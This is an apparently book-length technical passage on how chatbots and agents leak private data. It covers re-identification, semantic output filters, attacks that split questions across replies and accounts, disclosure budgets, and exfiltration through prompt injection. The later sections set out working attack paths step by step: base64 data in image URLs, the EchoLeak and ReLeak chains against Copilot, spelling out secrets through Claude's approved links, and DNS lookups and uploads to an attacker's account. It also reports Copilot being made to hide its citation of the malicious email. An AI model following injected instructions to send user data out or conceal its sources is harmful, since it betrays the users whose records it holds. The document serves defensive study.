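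Medical notes are closest to the insurer's case. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions and assumed an attacker already knew three facts about a patient. The attacker searched the cleaned collection for the best match and read the rest of that record. After a commercial tool from Azure had removed the identifiers, the attacker could still get 74% of the original information.

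The tool was working as intended when it left the symptoms in, because researchers who receive medical notes generally want them. Xin and colleagues also generated artificial notes with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. This protected patients best, but a model answering the exam questions did worse with those notes than with no notes.

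The same trade-off appears in the *AgentDoxx* interviews. Wen and Li edited 143 transcripts in several ways and measured how often 12 systems, on average, named the right person:

| Treatment | Characters changed | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
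| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking alone, at least one system still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the transcripts. Before masking, the figure would have been 100%, because the sample included only interviews whose speaker at least one system had identified. Masking usually failed because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a span of years mentioned together.

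False details worked best on average, but some systems detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. A support chatbot could hardly use this method, because it would give customers false information. The trained model is more promising. Wen and Li trained it on records of successful attacks, including the searches that led to a name, so it learned which combinations of facts could identify someone. They have not yet tested it against new kinds of attacker or on other groups of people.

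### Checking meaning instead of characters

An obvious way to address paraphrase is to use a filter that judges what an output conveys. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied leaks from agents' memories, retrieved documents and tools. They found that labelling outputs by meaning revealed useful leaks that exact matching had missed. Designers have tried several ways to automate that judgement.

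**Embedding similarity.** The filter computes an embedding for the protected text and another for the reply, and blocks the reply if the directions of the two embeddings are more similar than a set threshold. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested such a check on chatbots with hidden instructions. The check made direct attacks much less successful, but it often missed instructions that the chatbot had translated into French, because the embedding model was trained mainly on English.

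A better embedding model would probably handle the French. Length is a harder problem. The model in this test averages the embeddings of individual words, so a five-word mention of Pell's diagnosis in a 500-word letter would account for only 1% of the average. The operator could compare each sentence separately, but a reply can also be too short to match. If a stranger asks whether Pell has type 2 diabetes, "Yes" discloses the diagnosis without resembling anything in her record.

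A language model can read the protected record and the proposed output and decide whether one reveals the other. Xin and colleagues used a model this way in their measurements. It split each patient's record into single claims, such as a symptom or a habit, and compared each claim with the cleaned text. It scored a claim 1 if the text contained identical information and 3 if the text didn't support it. The researchers ran each comparison five times and took the most common score, because the model was not always consistent. An operator could use the same procedure as a filter and block a reply if any protected claim scored below 3, though five calls for every claim would be slow.

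FlowSeal, a defence for agents by Shim and colleagues, uses a second model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to get an exception. Ordinary software calls the model whenever an agent's attempt to write or share something needs the comparison, even if the agent doesn't classify the action as sensitive. In tests with eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the most permissive rival defence. These results are for the whole system, which also tracks where data came from, so they don't give an error rate for the comparison alone.

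A checking model that doesn't receive the conversation may be unable to determine whether "Yes" discloses anything, because that depends on the question. Including the question would solve this, but would also let the attacker pass instructions to the checker.

Some disclosures contain no private text for the second model to compare. Shim and colleagues describe an attacker who fills a shared page with true and false statements about someone and asks an agent to tidy it up. The agent refuses to change the true entries because they are sensitive, so the attacker learns which ones are true. For Pell, the attacker might type a list of five illnesses. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack obtained 34.7% of the protected items from an agent that relied on a model's own privacy judgement, and none from one protected by FlowSeal.

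**A statistical test.** Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to avoid measuring similarity at all. It asks how predictable a reply is to a model that has the hidden instructions. A reply that draws on them should be more predictable than one that doesn't, whatever words it uses. For a reply of n tokens, the test calculates roughly

> M = (1/n) × the sum of log Pr(token | hidden instructions, user's message, earlier tokens).

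Before the chatbot goes into service, the operator collects typical values of M for replies written with the hidden instructions and for replies written without them. When a new reply arrives, PromptKeeper calculates

> Λ = (density of M among replies written with the instructions) / (density of M among replies written without them).

A high Λ suggests a leak, so a reply passes only if Λ is below a cutoff c. The test assumes by default that a reply leaks, and the operator sets c so that a chosen share α of leaking replies will pass by mistake. Jiang and colleagues set α to 5%, but the actual share may differ, depending on how well the collected values represent real traffic. If a reply fails, the system writes a new one from generic instructions, because an open refusal would itself reveal information.

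They measured success by how closely an attacker's reconstruction matched the real instructions, on a scale with a maximum of 100. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 8B on one set of real instructions:

| Defence | Attack questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Telling the model to keep the instructions secret | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding similarity | 78.7 | 89.1 |
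| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No hidden instructions to leak | 73.2 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper stopped the direct attacks almost completely, bringing their scores close to the last row, which shows what an attacker can score by guessing. In the attack that used ordinary questions, such as "How can you help me?", a separate program reconstructed the instructions from the answers. This is disclosure by clues, because no answer has to repeat the instructions. The embedding check barely helped against this attack, while PromptKeeper removed about three-quarters of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and a little under 60% on the other model, Mistral 7B.

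PromptKeeper would be hard for the insurer to use for customer records. The insurer would have to collect typical values of M separately for each hidden text, which is practical for one fixed set of instructions but slow when every conversation brings in a different record. The test also needs the model's probabilities for every token, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide. It can detect that a reply depends on the hidden text, but not which part. If Pell asks about a claim, the reply should depend on her record, and the insurer only needs to know whether it reveals the diagnosis. Since M is an average, one revealing phrase may hardly change it in a long reply, and M varies widely by chance in a reply of two or three words.

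The attack questions in that experiment came from earlier publications, so it didn't test attackers who had studied PromptKeeper. Such attackers can extract much more. Shim and colleagues examined an older defence that told an agent to check identity and consent before sharing anything. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under the attacks the defence's designers had discovered. It leaked 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks, which presented the request as shared work, used the tidying trick or moved the disclosure to another channel.

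## Splitting data across replies and sessions

A filter that checks each reply separately can pass every reply and still let the whole secret out. Suppose a stranger asks the insurer's chatbot whether Joan Pell's PIN is below 5000, and it answers "Yes". The stranger asks whether the PIN is below 2500, gets "No", and keeps halving the range. Fourteen answers are always enough to find the PIN, because 2^14 is more than the 10,000 possible PINs. A filter that searches for her PIN, 4071, would match none of those answers.

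The stranger could also get one digit, or about 3.3 bits, in each of four sessions. A filter that keeps no record of earlier sessions can't detect that the last digit cuts the stranger's list from ten candidates to one.

Many models would refuse such blunt questions about a PIN, so splitting works better when each question looks routine. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Together, their answers show that a man named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. Lahjouji and Colaco call this composition and consider it the kind of disclosure that step-by-step controls address least.

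Disclosures can also build up without an attacker. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a test in which an assistant did a series of tasks for a user whose personal details were suitable for some tasks but not others. After 48 tasks, a small model had disclosed about 26% of the details in at least one task where they didn't belong. Extra training on judging each disclosure in its context kept the figure below 5%.

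Long conversations don't always leak much more than short ones, though. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 exchanges with agents for up to 20 turns. Of the 311 protected values that the agents disclosed through their behaviour, 188 came out in the second or third turn and only 69 in the last ten. Against attacks like those, a filter that worked well in the first few turns would prevent most of the disclosures.

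Some measurements would miss private data that a chatbot reveals a little at a time. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) keeps a running count of the personal details revealed over a conversation, but it counts only exact copies, so a PIN revealed through fourteen yes/no answers would add nothing to the count.

### What happened with statistical databases

Statisticians met this problem long before chatbots existed. Suppose the insurer lets researchers ask for totals, but refuses any total that covers fewer than 50 customers. Someone who knows that Pell is the only bakery owner in her town asks two questions:

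- How many customers in the town have type 2 diabetes? The answer is 31.
- How many customers in the town who don't own a bakery have type 2 diabetes? The answer is 30.

The difference between the two totals is Pell's figure. The size rule allows both totals because each covers hundreds of people. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) notes that attackers can easily build a sequence of questions like this for any group of records, including a single record.

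Adding small random errors to the totals would stop this particular subtraction, but an attacker can ask more questions. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors have to be. They treated a database as a list of n bits, one per person, where 1 might mean "has diabetes". A question picks a group of people, and the answer is the sum of their bits plus some error. The attack has three steps:

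1. Ask for the totals of many randomly chosen groups.
2. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving many constraints at once, to find a number between 0 and 1 for each person so that every total comes out within the allowed error.
3. Round each number to 0 or 1.

This works because a guess that is wrong about many people would miss some totals by more than the allowed error. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker recovers nearly the whole database. With 10,000 customers, √n is 100, so changing each total by up to five would protect hardly anyone from an attacker with enough questions. Later work showed that reconstruction can succeed even if almost 24% of the answers are completely wrong.

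The computation takes little time. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack of this kind on Diffix, a real system that gives noisy answers to statistical questions. In simulations of a similar system, a personal laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

### Checking each question against the earlier ones

Query auditing is a defence that records past questions and answers. Before answering a new question, the auditor checks whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value.

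Suppose a database has already disclosed that exactly one of Pell, Ames and Boyd has diabetes, and exactly one of Ames and Cole. Someone then asks how many of Boyd and Cole have it, and the answer is one. If Ames had it, Cole wouldn't, so Boyd would, and two people in the first group would have it. So Ames doesn't have it, Cole does, Boyd doesn't, and Pell does. Together the three totals reveal whether each of the four people has diabetes, though no single total reveals this for anyone. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, uses the same equations to show that the type of data matters. If the values could be any numbers and not just 0 or 1, the three totals wouldn't determine any of them.

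A refusal can also give information away. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. A largest value of 6 would be safe to reveal, because the user couldn't tell which number was 6 or what the other two were. Only a largest value of 5 would give anything away, because then all three numbers must be 5. So the user can conclude from the refusal that all three are 5.

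In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim solved this by having the auditor decide whether to answer without looking at the data. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has, so the user could have predicted a refusal and learns nothing from it. But the auditor has to refuse whenever even one possible answer would be revealing. After disclosing the sum of 15, it would always refuse to give the largest number, even if the numbers were 4, 5 and 6 and the answer would have been harmless.

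### Measuring what an attacker has worked out

An auditor can solve equations about totals, but a chatbot replies in free text, so *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker's beliefs change. The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, the kind string-level filters are designed for, tries to force a forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary tries to learn something and may do so entirely through permitted replies.

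For the inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

> leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after the whole exchange. The logarithm measures how much the probability rose. Multiplying by p_after gives little weight to a rise that leaves the attacker still very unsure. Without that factor, going from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as going from 10% to 90%.

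Here is the result, with logarithms to base 2, for a stranger who learns a random PIN one digit at a time:

| Digits known | Probability of the correct PIN | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003 bits |
| 2 | 1% | 0.07 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 1.0 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 13.3 bits |

Nearly all the leakage happens when the stranger gets the last digit. A filter that assumed the stranger started every session with no knowledge would record 0.003 bits for each of the four sessions.

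The paper proves a limit on the total. If the expected leakage from any single reply is at most ε, then

> total expected leakage over k replies ≤ kε + D,

where D allows for replies that depend on each other in other ways than through the secret. D is zero when the secret completely determines each reply, as it does with the digits of a PIN. The limit ε has to hold for every state of knowledge an attacker might start from, including knowing three of the four digits. For that attacker, the last digit is worth 3.3 bits, and four times 3.3 correctly gives 13.3. An operator who considered only complete strangers would set ε at 0.003 and badly underestimate the total.

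One way to enforce the limit is to return a blank at random. The filter passes the real reply with probability t, where

> t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from one unfiltered reply),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If a reply could leak 3.3 bits and the insurer allows 0.033, then t is 1%, and 99 of every 100 replies are blank. Honest customers get the same blanks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that wherever the filter works like this, the chatbot's usefulness falls to the fraction t of what it was.

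They also prove a trade-off for every filter that meets the limit. An honest user can learn much from a reply only if the user's question is largely separate from the secret, or if the reply makes an attacker more confident of something the attacker is allowed to learn. The date of Pell's last claim doesn't reveal her PIN, so a filter can protect the PIN without making that answer worse. A list of the drugs the insurer has paid for is harder to handle, because it helps Pell check her bill but also reveals her diagnosis.

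The paper's experiments used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, not personal data. An attacking model split each question into innocent-looking parts, which generally extracted more information than a conventional attack and set off the filters less often. The results support the idea that splitting requests can get information past filters, but they don't show how quickly customer records would leak.

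### How many questions an attack needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the length of an attack to the amount of information in each reply. They find that the number of queries needed, N, scales as

> log2(1/ε) / I.

Here ε is the failure rate that the attacker will tolerate (not the leakage limit in the previous formulas), and I is the average number of bits that one reply conveys about the target. If ε is 1% and I is 0.1 bits, the formula gives about 66 queries. Halving I doubles that to about 133, but cutting ε to 0.1% while I stays at 0.1 bits raises it only to about 100. An attacker who gets a small hint from every reply can therefore become very sure of the answer with modestly more queries.

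The formula is better as a guide to how N grows than as an exact minimum. If the chatbot answers a yes/no question correctly every time, I is one bit and a single query settles the matter, but the formula gives 6.6. It suits unreliable hints, which an attacker has to collect until the errors average out. For a secret with K equally likely values, the paper has another bound that also works for exact answers:

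> N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / I

For Pell's PIN, K is 10,000. With one bit per reply and a 1% failure rate, the bound is 12.2, so the attacker needs at least 13 queries. Repeatedly halving the range takes at most 14, so it is close to the best possible method.

Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries attackers needed to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful replies, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Across seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. With the model's probabilities for each token, they needed about a hundred, and with its full reasoning, a few dozen. An operator can therefore slow an attack considerably by hiding the probabilities and the reasoning, without changing the answers.

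When the attacks adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information per query (I) roughly halved the number of queries, as the formula predicts. Attacks that only reworded fixed requests took far longer and didn't follow this pattern. The researchers had to estimate I with methods that tend to underestimate it, so the pattern is more convincing than the formula's exact query counts.

### Filters that remember the conversation

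The simplest filter that keeps earlier replies joins them together and searches the result. It would catch a PIN that the chatbot gave in two halves, one straight after the other. If it also searched for the digits scattered across separate replies, it would raise constant false alarms, because most long conversations about bills contain 4, 0, 7 and 1 in that order. It would still miss a PIN revealed through fourteen "Yes" or "No" replies, because they contain no digits.

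A language model with the earlier questions in front of it could do better. Patil and colleagues tested this on 119 scenarios in which an attacker had to combine answers from several agents. They gave the attacker a correct plan, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether it could think of one. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful questions on which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the share of harmless questions that succeeded:

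| What the defending agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The same, with the list and past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| An estimate of what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
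| Pooled histories, with any agent able to block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Seeing past queries helped GPT-5 a great deal and barely worsened its answers to harmless questions, but Qwen did slightly worse with them than without. A record of the conversation is useful only if the model can work out what the pieces reveal together. Pooling the agents' histories helped the two weaker models much more, perhaps because each agent could then see what the attacker had asked the others. Around a third of the harmless questions failed even under the lightest defence, so some attacks probably failed because of ordinary mistakes rather than because an agent blocked them.

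An attacker can also hide the important questions among many innocent ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a detector that keeps only the most suspicious requests from a user's history, so innocent ones don't push them out. It worked better than judging requests separately, but needed one extra model call. The tests were about dangerous knowledge, not private data, and assumed the operator could trace all of an attacker's requests to one user.

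### Disclosure budgets

An operator can also set a limit on total disclosure and deduct from it with each reply. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, includes a proof that the limit has to apply to running totals. An agent can't leak more secret information than it has read in total, or more than it has sent out in total. Suppose the chatbot reads Pell's PIN once and then answers fourteen yes/no questions. It has read 13.3 bits and sent out up to 14, so the whole PIN may have leaked. An operator who took the smaller amount for each request separately would count one bit for the first request and none for the other thirteen, because the chatbot read nothing new. *L3M* proposes making the deduction when the agent reads a secret, because software can't reliably identify afterwards which outputs depend on it.

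In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built a working budget for a different situation, where a user's device holds private documents and gets help from a cloud model. The device measures how much the documents change each token of the answer, and stops using them when the budget runs out. The budget is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing a random six-digit code is at most 34%, and its chance of guessing a four-digit PIN is at most about 51%. Budgets add up across answers, so two answers at 4 nats each raise the limit for the PIN to about 90%, and after three the budget guarantees no protection. These are worst cases. In a test with a planted six-digit code, budgets of 4 and 16 nats both kept the code out of the answers.

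The budgets also removed most of the benefit of using the documents. On maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model, a small model on the device scored 41% alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and an unlimited budget. With a budget of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to the cloud model's accuracy without the numbers. The solutions needed 52 to 72 nats on average because the private numbers appeared in each step.

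Disclosure budgets lower plan quality less when most tasks need different data. *PlanTwin* (2026) gives each stored item its own budget and withholds details about the item once that budget runs out. Over 58 tasks, the average quality of the agent's plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. On coding tasks, which kept returning to the same items, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

An information budget large enough to keep an agent useful may be too large to protect a short secret. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, has two such budgets. In replays of recorded attacks, capping both at 32 bits lowered task success by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The budgets are meant to stop prompt injection rather than protect a stored value, but 32 bits is enough to hold two four-digit PINs.

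### Attackers with several accounts

A per-user limit fails if the attacker can open more accounts or work with other people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can solve this from the requests alone. If three accounts ask for three pieces of something, the operator's records are identical whether one person is collecting the pieces or three strangers each want one. The monitor could still block a request that many honest users make, but that would block those users too. In tests on programming tasks, none of the ten defences stopped the attacks while keeping false alarms within the set limits. Sun and colleagues conclude that an operator also needs a measure such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts.

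The insurer has an advantage over the operator in those tests, because hardly anyone except Pell has a reason to ask about her PIN, while many people have good reasons to ask for the same piece of code. The insurer can therefore attach the budget to the PIN and count every reply that depends on the PIN against it, whoever asked. Four accounts that each obtained one digit would then use up the same budget.

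This lets someone exhaust the budget deliberately, leaving Pell unable to get answers about her own record. The insurer also has to decide when to renew each budget. It can safely renew the PIN's budget whenever Pell changes her PIN, but she can't change her diagnosis, and anyone who has learned part of it will still know that part after the budget is renewed.

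## Links, images and tool calls that carry data out

A budget for Joan Pell's PIN works only if the insurer counts every output that depends on the PIN, including outputs that nobody reads. An image link in a model's output makes a browser fetch a picture, and a tool call runs a program. Both can send data to someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a web server.

### How a picture can carry a PIN

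Most chatbots format their replies in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes the picture's web address and the user's browser fetches it. An address can have extra text after the site's name, and the browser sends that text to the site as part of the request.

Suppose Pell asks the insurer's chatbot to summarise a letter in which someone has hidden instructions. Software has already added her record to the context. If the prompt injection succeeds, the PIN can leave like this:

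1. The model writes the summary and adds an image link. The address belongs to the attacker's server and ends in NDA3MQ==, which is 4071 in base64.
2. The chat page converts the link into an image, and Pell's browser requests it from the server. Browsers do this automatically, so Pell doesn't have to click on anything.
3. The server records the requested address in its log and sends back a picture, which can be a single transparent pixel.
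4. The attacker reads the log and decodes the PIN.

A filter could look for "4071" at several points along this path:

| Place | What is there | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| The model's raw output | The summary and the image link | No match, unless the filter decodes base64 |
| The reply on Pell's screen | The summary and perhaps a picture | No match |
| The browser's request | The full address | An output filter doesn't check it |
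| The server's log | The full address | The insurer has no access |

The recipient who matters here is the owner of the server, and a filter on the visible reply never checks what that person receives.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) also describes a version with an ordinary link. The link's address holds the data in the same way, but the data is sent only if the user clicks.

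### From Bing Chat to ReLeak

*Bing Chat*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an early case from 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and Rehberger showed that a comment or advertisement on the page could contain instructions for the chatbot. After two normal turns of conversation, the chatbot displayed an image whose address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. The summary was in base64, so searching the chatbot's output for the secret would have failed.

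Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. As far as he could tell, part of the fix was a Content Security Policy, which a website sends to the browser to list where a page may load pictures, scripts and other content from. The browser blocks everything else, whatever the model has written. Bing Chat's new policy allowed pictures from four Bing addresses.

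In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) explains it in detail in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the instructions. The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat and files it had just retrieved.

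Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed the email, which never mentioned AI and appeared to give instructions to the person receiving it.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but Markdown has more than one way to write a link and the software recognised only some of them.
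- A content policy restricted pictures to a list of nearly 30 entries, most of them Microsoft's own sites. One entry covered Teams, Microsoft's chat service, which had a feature that fetched other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request and the data on to the attacker's server.

The employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. Copilot normally cites the messages it uses, but the researchers' instructions stopped it from citing the email.

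The later case study *EchoLeak* (2025) dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero click exploit targeting Microsoft 365* (2025).

In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a one-click attack on Copilot's search feature that could steal emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. In December, the group that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) gave the three attacks their collective name.

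All three ReLeak attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open, but the data got out by different routes. In the first, Copilot put confidential data into an image's URL. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

In the second attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in its address. Microsoft's background software later followed the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended. A filter on the chat reply might have checked only a message about a new file.

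The third attack used Copilot's ability to run Python code. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers still found a way to send data out, and Microsoft rated the flaw "critical".

According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Customers didn't need to install anything, and neither company knew of any thefts.

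Cato, which sells security products for AI, complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It has a commercial reason to say so, but Microsoft confirmed and fixed all three flaws. The Bing attack is the strongest evidence for the complaint because, like EchoLeak, it relied on a trusted Microsoft service that would contact an untrusted server.

### Controlling where requests can go

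Unlike a string-level filter, the controls that Microsoft added to Bing Chat restrict where a request can go, whatever it contains, so an attacker gains nothing by encoding or paraphrasing the data. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic because it is certain to stop a particular attack, even though the model itself behaves unpredictably. It calls classifiers probabilistic because they only make an attack less likely to work.

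The simplest such control is an allow-list, a list of the sites that the system may contact. If a list approves a whole site, it approves every address on the site, however much data the address contains. The operator therefore has to know three things about each site:

- whether its owner may receive the data
- whether anyone else can read what arrives there
- whether it forwards requests to other sites

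The Teams entry in Copilot's policy failed on the last point. Long lists are hard to check this way, especially when one entry covers every service under a company's name.

A content policy is an allow-list that the browser enforces, so it covers only what the browser loads for that page. An image policy doesn't stop a user from clicking a link. It also doesn't affect a program that opens a saved file on one of Microsoft's servers, or code running in a sandbox.

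Some services fetch pictures through an image proxy, a server that requests the picture and passes it to the browser. Email providers use proxies to keep senders from learning a reader's network address. A proxy alone doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because it has to send the picture's full URL, which contains the data, to the attacker's server. In EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack, Microsoft's services sent the request to the attacker's server in this way.

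A proxy helps if it refuses any address the operator hasn't approved in advance. The insurer could go further and keep copies of its logo and a few diagrams on its own server. The model would then pick a picture by number, and no outside server would receive a request.

Google took a stricter approach for its Gemini assistant. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that its software identifies pictures from external addresses and doesn't display them. This is less convenient for users, but it avoids having to judge which sites are safe. The software still has to recognise every way of writing a picture, which Copilot's link removal failed to do. An operator can make that easier by converting the reply from Markdown to HTML before checking it, because all the Markdown notations for a picture turn into the same HTML element.

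Vendors don't always agree that they should fix such a leak. Checkmarx found a similar route in Microsoft's Copilot Chat and reports that Microsoft didn't commit to fixing it, because it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

### Spelling out a name with approved links

An operator can also approve exact addresses instead of whole sites. Anthropic did this for web_fetch, a tool that lets Claude read web pages. *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) quotes the September 2025 documentation, which said that Claude couldn't construct addresses itself. Claude could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those the user had typed or an earlier search or fetch had returned.

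This rule blocks the usual attack, in which a malicious page might tell Claude to add Pell's PIN to the end of an address. The tool would refuse because that address had never appeared before. Anthropic still warned of some risk and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Willison was more confident about the Claude app and wrote that nobody could use its version of the tool to steal data.

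In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could get Claude to leak private facts about a user through the links it followed (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and gave Claude a pretext for following the links that spelled out the facts, which came from Claude's memory of earlier chats. The tool allowed every request because each address was a link on a page Claude had already fetched, not one Claude had constructed. The requests in the server's log spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a person to notice.

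The counting argument for replies explains why the rule failed. If a page has N approved links, choosing one of them can convey up to log2(N) bits:

| Links on the page | Bits per choice | Choices needed for a four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 |

A filter that searched each address for "4071" could miss the PIN, since an attacker can label the links however they like. Limiting the number of requests would help only if the limit were very low. Developers can set such a limit for web_fetch, and Willison's example sets it at five, which is enough to load a page with ten links and then spell out the PIN with four more requests.

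*The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, points out that requesting a page sends information out even when the tool can only read. An operator who treats tools that read as safe and tools that write as dangerous would wrongly classify web_fetch as safe because it can't change anything on a website.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the flaw by stopping web_fetch from following links on pages it had fetched, so the tool can now open only addresses that users type or that Anthropic's search tool returns. This blocks Paul's route but makes Claude less useful for browsing a site.

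The fix leaves some capacity because Claude still chooses among search results, and a choice among ten results can convey up to 3.3 bits to someone who owns all ten sites. That attack would be much harder, because the attacker would have to get suitable pages into the results and couldn't generate new links as the conversation went on.

The rule also offers less protection in applications that other companies build with the tool. Willison noted in 2025 that the rule allows any address in a user's message, but many applications paste emails or documents into those messages. Any addresses an attacker put in such an email would then be allowed.

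### Emails, lookups, uploads and public posts

An agent has many other ways to send data, and an output filter may not check any of them. Each kind of action has its own recipients:

| Action | What can hold the data | Who can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The text, subject, attachments or choice of addressee | The addressee |
| Searching the web | The search terms | The search company |
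| Looking up a site's name | The name | Whoever runs the name server |
| Uploading a file | The file and its title | The owner of the receiving account |
| Messaging another agent | The message | The other agent's operator |
| Posting to a public repository | The text, code or pictures | Anyone |

Name lookups can carry data out even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Before a program can contact a website, the computer has to convert the site's name into a numerical address by asking a name server, which the domain's owner can run. If an agent looked up a name that began with "4071" under the attacker's domain, the attacker's name server would receive the PIN in the query.

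A search can disclose private data even without an attacker. If Pell asks the chatbot about a letter and it searches for her name together with "type 2 diabetes", the search company receives the diagnosis, even if the reply to Pell is proper.

Messages between agents can also leave the insurer without appearing on anybody's screen. Suppose the chatbot asks another company's billing agent to check a claim and attaches Pell's whole record. The billing agent may need only the date and the amount, but its operator now has her PIN and diagnosis too. A filter that checks only the chatbot's final reply, "Your claim was paid on Tuesday", misses the leak.

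**Uploads** can get past an allow-list when an approved site accepts files from the public. *Claude Pirate* (2025), also by Rehberger, describes how injected instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account from the sandbox where it runs code. The sandbox was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers, and anyone can open an account there, so the attacker could collect the files from an approved site.

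For a long time Claude refused the injected instructions, apparently because they contained a visible access key that looked suspicious. That refusal depended on the model's judgement, so it wasn't guaranteed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* proposed a firmer rule that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This rule would check whose account receives a file, as well as which company's server it goes to. Users could also turn the network feature off or approve only specific sites.

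An attacker can use a public repository to collect data without running a server. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a case involving a tool that connects agents to GitHub. An attacker could leave instructions in a public bug report. An agent working for the project's owner would then use the tool's ordinary features to read the report, open the owner's private repositories and put information from them into a public proposal for a code change.

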